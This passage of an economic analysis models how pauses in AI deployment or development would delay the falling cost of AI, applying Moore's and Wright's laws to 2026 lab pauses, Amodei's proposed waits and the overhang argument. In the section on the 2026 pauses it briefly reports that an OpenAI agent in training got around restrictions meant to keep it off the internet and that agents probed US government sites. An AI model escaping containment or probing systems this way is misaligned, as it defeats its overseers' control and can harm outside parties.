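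For example, suppose s is 20%, the delay is three months, and production grows 4-fold a year, like Anthropic's spending on computing. Costs would then be about 2% higher if α is 0.32 and about 7% higher if α is 1.11. With 10-fold growth, they would be 3% and 11% higher. When prices fall 13-fold a year, even an 11% increase offsets only about two weeks of normal decline.

The gap would also shrink after the full release, because the missing output would be a smaller share of the total as the total grew. The 20% figure is probably too high for most models, since customers who can't get the new one will usually use an older model or a competitor's. The calculation assumes that the laboratory learns as much from a typical token as from one produced by its newest model. If it learns more from the newest model's tokens, the effect would be larger.

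### Prices while new releases stop

The price customers pay can change at a different rate from the underlying cost. In Zhu's data, existing models got only about 7% cheaper a year, so if no laboratory could release anything new for a year, the price of a given capability might hardly fall, even under Moore's law. The laboratories would still be finding ways to make AI cheaper, and the price could drop about 12-fold at once when the pause ended.

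Such a pause would have little lasting effect on the cost trend. If continued use of existing models made cumulative production grow 5-fold that year instead of 10-fold, and w were 0.5, costs would end up 1.8 months behind the original trend. Anyone who judged the policy by prices during the pause would badly overestimate its lasting effect.

### When others carry on

The formula for staged release also works for a stop in one country, with s as that country's share of world production. If a country with 40% of the world's AI use stopped for a year and no one else changed their plans, costs at the end of the year would be 28% higher than without the stop, with w at 0.5. That is a delay of a little over one month, compared with six months if the whole world stopped. The delay is less than proportional to the country's share because the other 60% would still be growing quickly.

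This assumes that everyone learns equally from everyone else's production. In Irwin and Klenow's study of memory chips, a rival's output helped a company only a third as much as its own. Nobody has measured the same ratio for AI, but suppose it is also a third, and that five companies of equal size serve the whole market. One of them then stops for a year. With w at 0.5, costs at the end would compare with the normal path as follows:

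| | Customers go without AI | Customers switch to the other four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company that stops | 31% higher | 18% higher |
| Each of the others | 8% higher | 3% lower |

If customers switch to rivals, the company that stops falls behind, and its rivals get slightly ahead of where they would have been. The public hardly loses anything. A restriction on one company could thus hurt that company badly while having almost no effect on the price of AI.

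Companies can also learn from a rival's models through distillation. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", which suggests that the company considers the practice a serious problem. A laboratory that withholds a model prevents rivals from distilling it into cheaper ones, which could slow the fall in price even if nobody learns anything from serving tokens. Open-weight models work against this slowdown, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running and improving it after its developer stops.

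### Which use matters, and what people forget

A ban on public use would stop only part of production, because laboratories would still train models and use them internally. If w is 0.5 and half of the production effect comes from public use, a 12-month ban would put costs 3 months behind, compared with 6 months if all production stopped.

The ban could also affect the time trend through research budgets. If lost revenue slowed the rest of the progress by a quarter during the ban, the total delay would rise from 3 months to 4.5. If chips that customers no longer needed sped up that progress by 10%, the delay would fall to 2.4 months. The speedup might be more likely in a short ban, and the slowdown in a long one.

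Forgetting would make a stop worse at first. If experience fades at rate d while production is halted, the delay at the end of the halt is:

delay = wT(1 + d/g)

If experience were forgotten at Lockheed's rate (d = 0.49 a year), a 6-month delay would grow to 7.3 months with 10-fold yearly growth, and most of the extra delay would disappear within a year of restarting. In an industry growing at a rate of 0.2 a year, the same forgetting would more than triple the delay. Forgetting matters less when growth is fast because most experience is recent and producers can quickly replace what they lose. AI companies also probably forget more slowly than Lockheed did because they keep their code.

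### Stopping development instead

A development pause reverses the predictions of the two laws. Customers keep using existing models, so Z keeps growing, but the research behind the time trend stops. If all of m comes from that research, the delay is:

delay = (1 − w)T

A 12-month pause in development would delay cost declines by 12 months under Moore's law and not at all under Wright's law. With w at 0.5, the delay would be 6 months, the same as after a 12-month halt in use.

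The formula for Wright's law counts tokens as production. If laboratories instead learn by training models, a development pause stops the relevant production, and Wright's law also predicts a delay. Better chips, which come from outside the laboratories, account for roughly a sixth of AI's price decline, and chipmakers would keep working during a short pause. Under Moore's law, their progress would reduce the delay from 12 months to about 10.

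### The pauses and proposals of 2026

Most of the slowdowns that AI companies carried out or proposed in 2026 restricted development, while the US government's restrictions fell mainly on deployment.

| Measure | Length | What it limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Development |
| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | At least 6 weeks | Development |
| Dario Amodei's proposed wait | 60 to 90 days per model | Development |
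| Anthropic's trial of that wait | 14 days per model | Development |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Until safeguards improve | Deployment |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Several weeks | Deployment |
| Delayed, tiered release of GPT-5.6 | Not fixed | Deployment |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None | Neither |

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped that training run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to developers kept working, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI later dated the pause from September 20 to October 1 in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

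Even if every laboratory in the world had paused for those 11 days and Moore's law held, prices would have ended up at most 8% higher than otherwise. With w at 0.5, the figure would be 4%. Since only one company paused, the real effect was surely smaller. The delay to OpenAI's own next model may have been longer than 11 days, because the company decided to start a new training run instead of resuming the one it had stopped.

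The effects of repeated pauses would add up. Fortune (2026) reported an earlier two-week pause in OpenAI's training, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to "hit pause" again. If all laboratories stopped development for two weeks in every quarter, and w were 0.5, prices would fall about 11-fold a year instead of 13-fold.

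Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not change the availability of current models. If Anthropic produces a fifth of the progress behind the time trend and its rivals keep their current pace, a six-week delay would set the industry back about eight days under Moore's law and four days with w at 0.5.

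Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up about half its lead, even if the public barely notices a change in prices.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the delay was announced. This is weak evidence of how investors react to delays, because rumors about an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking were circulating at the same time. But it doesn't support the fear that even a short delay would drive away investors who fund research. Investors could react differently to a long delay with no end date.

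Amodei also proposed that after training a much stronger model, a company should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, which Amodei says may become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait restricts one internal use of the model but does not by itself stop the company from selling it.

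Its effect depends on how much the new model would speed up research. Suppose research would go v times as fast with the new model as with the previous one. During a wait of W days, the company does only W/v days' worth of work at the faster pace, so it loses:

W(1 − 1/v)

| Speed of research with the new model | Days lost in a 14-day wait | In a 60-day wait | In a 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
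| 1.2 times as fast | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Twice as fast | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| Ten times as fast | 13 | 54 | 81 |

The Straits Times reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Older models already provide some of that help, so one new model probably adds less than a doubling. For now, a 90-day wait might delay progress by a few weeks per model. If models came out every six months and each doubled the speed of research, the wait would stretch six months of work to seven and a half. In that case, if every laboratory waited and w were 0.5, prices would fall about 10-fold a year instead of 13-fold.

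The wait is useful because it has little effect while AI contributes little to research, and a much larger effect if that contribution grows very rapidly. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds a year in which each model helps to build the next, however fast the models become. A 14-day wait would allow 26, which is hardly a limit at present.

Amodei has considered two broader ways to slow development: limiting the computing power companies can use for research, or blocking new models until their safeguards are ready. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A limit on research computing would leave more chips for customers, which could make existing models cheaper while new ones arrived more slowly. Blocking a model's release would keep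 customers from getting both its savings and its new abilities.

Johnson also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects misuse. The US government had imposed restrictions earlier in the year. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

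If the suspended Anthropic models would have made up 20% of the world's AI use for three weeks, the staged-release formula gives a cost increase of about 1% with α at 0.32 and 3% with α at 1.11. The true effect was probably smaller, because many customers could switch to other models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were giving new models to selected partners first, and that neither company was stopping. Restrictions like these are too short and too narrow to affect an experience curve much under either law.

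In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies released the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the day after its release. The letter did not ask any company to slow down right away, so its direct effect on costs is zero under both laws. It could still affect costs indirectly if investors took it as a sign that governments would restrict AI later. The tools it asks for would mainly slow development and might have little effect on the use of existing models.

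### The overhang argument

Critics of pauses often argue that progress would jump when a pause ended. Chips would keep improving while companies were not allowed to train stronger models, which would create unused capacity, called an overhang. Companies would then rush to use the better chips and might skip several intermediate models whose problems would have been easier to find and fix.

The argument assumes that whatever accumulates during the pause follows Moore's law, with chips improving on schedule even though the companies that buy them are doing less with them. If chips improved only through production, and the pause reduced production, less would accumulate.

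For a stop in use, the mixed law gives the size of the jump. Of the progress that would normally happen during a stop of length T, the part due to time continues out of customers' sight and reaches them all at once when the stop ends. The part due to production does not happen:

jump = (1 − w)T

lasting delay = wT

The sudden price drop at the end of a pause and the lasting delay, both measured in months of progress, always add up to T, the length of the pause. With w at 0.5, a 12-month stop ends in a sudden 3.6-fold price drop that still leaves prices 6 months behind where they would have been. For a development pause, the same rule applies to frontier capability, with w replaced by the fraction of progress that stops. So for a pause of a given length, the bigger the jump a critic expects at the end, the less lasting delay they should expect.

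Better chips alone would produce only a modest jump. Their performance per dollar rises 49% a year, or 22% in six months, while training computing normally grows 5-fold a year. With unchanged budgets, a company that resumed training after six months would therefore have gained about a month and a half of normal growth in computing. If budgets and data centers had kept growing too, it could have nearly all the computing power it would have had without the pause. Most of the overhang therefore comes from money and chips already bought or ordered.

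The overhang would be worst if a government stopped companies from training new models but let them sell old ones, because the revenue would pay for chips that they could not yet use for training. Also restricting deployment would reduce the overhang, but would deprive people of existing AI.

One good reply to the overhang argument is that in a long pause, companies would probably cancel orders for chips they were not allowed to use, and chipmakers might then invest less in better ones. This reply is weak for a pause of a few months, because most orders would already be in place, but much stronger for a pause of several years.

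A government could also lift the restriction gradually. If half of all progress continued during a 12-month pause, progress would jump ahead by six months at the end. Letting developers advance at one and a half times the normal pace would spread that jump over a year. But the government would need a good way to measure the pace of progress, and laboratories that had waited a year would press it to let them go faster.

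Another reply, made in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), is that a jump may be worth accepting if people use the pause well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that current models are good enough for such research. If safety work done during the pause applies to later models, a sudden advance would be less dangerous than the same advance without preparation. The pause would help less, and the jump would be a serious drawback, if each new generation brings problems that nobody could have studied in the previous one.

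Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that companies may need to slow down so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A pause in releases followed by a large jump would give banks and hospitals time to improve their security, but no experience with the systems they would need to defend against. Staged release could give some of them that experience early.

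### How supporters and opponents read the same numbers

If a 12-month pause in use leaves costs 6 months behind where they would have been, a supporter of slowing AI may see six months gained for safety research, while an opponent may see six months in which hospitals and schools pay more than they need to. They agree on the length of the delay but disagree about whether to hurry toward cheaper AI.

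Under Moore's law, prices would catch up after a pause in deployment, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. Someone who wants a brief pause to fix a security problem can say that it would do no lasting harm. The same result will discourage someone who wants to postpone dangerous AI by years, because restricting use would not achieve that. Under Wright's law, a pause would delay dangerous AI for longer, but it would also set back price declines more.

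Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Restricting use would be a slow way to gain that time. Even if the frontier slowed as much as the cost decline, a one-year delay would require a stop of two years if w is 0.5, or about three and a half years if w is 0.29. Limiting development directly would probably gain more time per year of restriction, without taking existing models away from anyone. Even a short delay can be useful. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

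An opponent can argue without contradiction that restricting use would be both expensive and useless if laboratories kept improving their strongest models in private. This is a strong objection to limiting deployment alone, but it does not apply to limiting development.

Many opponents worry more about rivals. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China (Condon). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also opposes a full stop, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States has room for some caution. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, and notes that there are other ways to slow China down, such as restricting its access to chips.

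Leakage weakens the case for one country slowing alone, but it also reduces the harm. If other countries carry on and their savings spread, a country that restricts AI will find it nearly as cheap when it lifts the restriction, but the world will have gained little time. An international agreement would gain more time and delay more of the savings, which may be why the "Pacing the Frontier" letter calls for one set of tools for the whole frontier rather than restraint by each company.

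The harm from delaying AI's benefits is hardest to dismiss when lives are at stake. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is more like risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, because waiting is also dangerous.

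How long a delay is acceptable depends on how much it reduces risk. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years unless a catastrophe prevented them all. A six-month delay would give up 1% of the benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point. For someone who expects to live only ten more years and cares only about that time, the reduction would have to be about five points. People who count future generations would accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

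How long those benefits are delayed depends on which law holds. Under either law, a one-year stop in use would leave people without existing AI for that year. But a medical use of AI that would have become affordable in three years would still become affordable on time under Moore's law, six months late with w at 0.5, and a year late under Wright's law.
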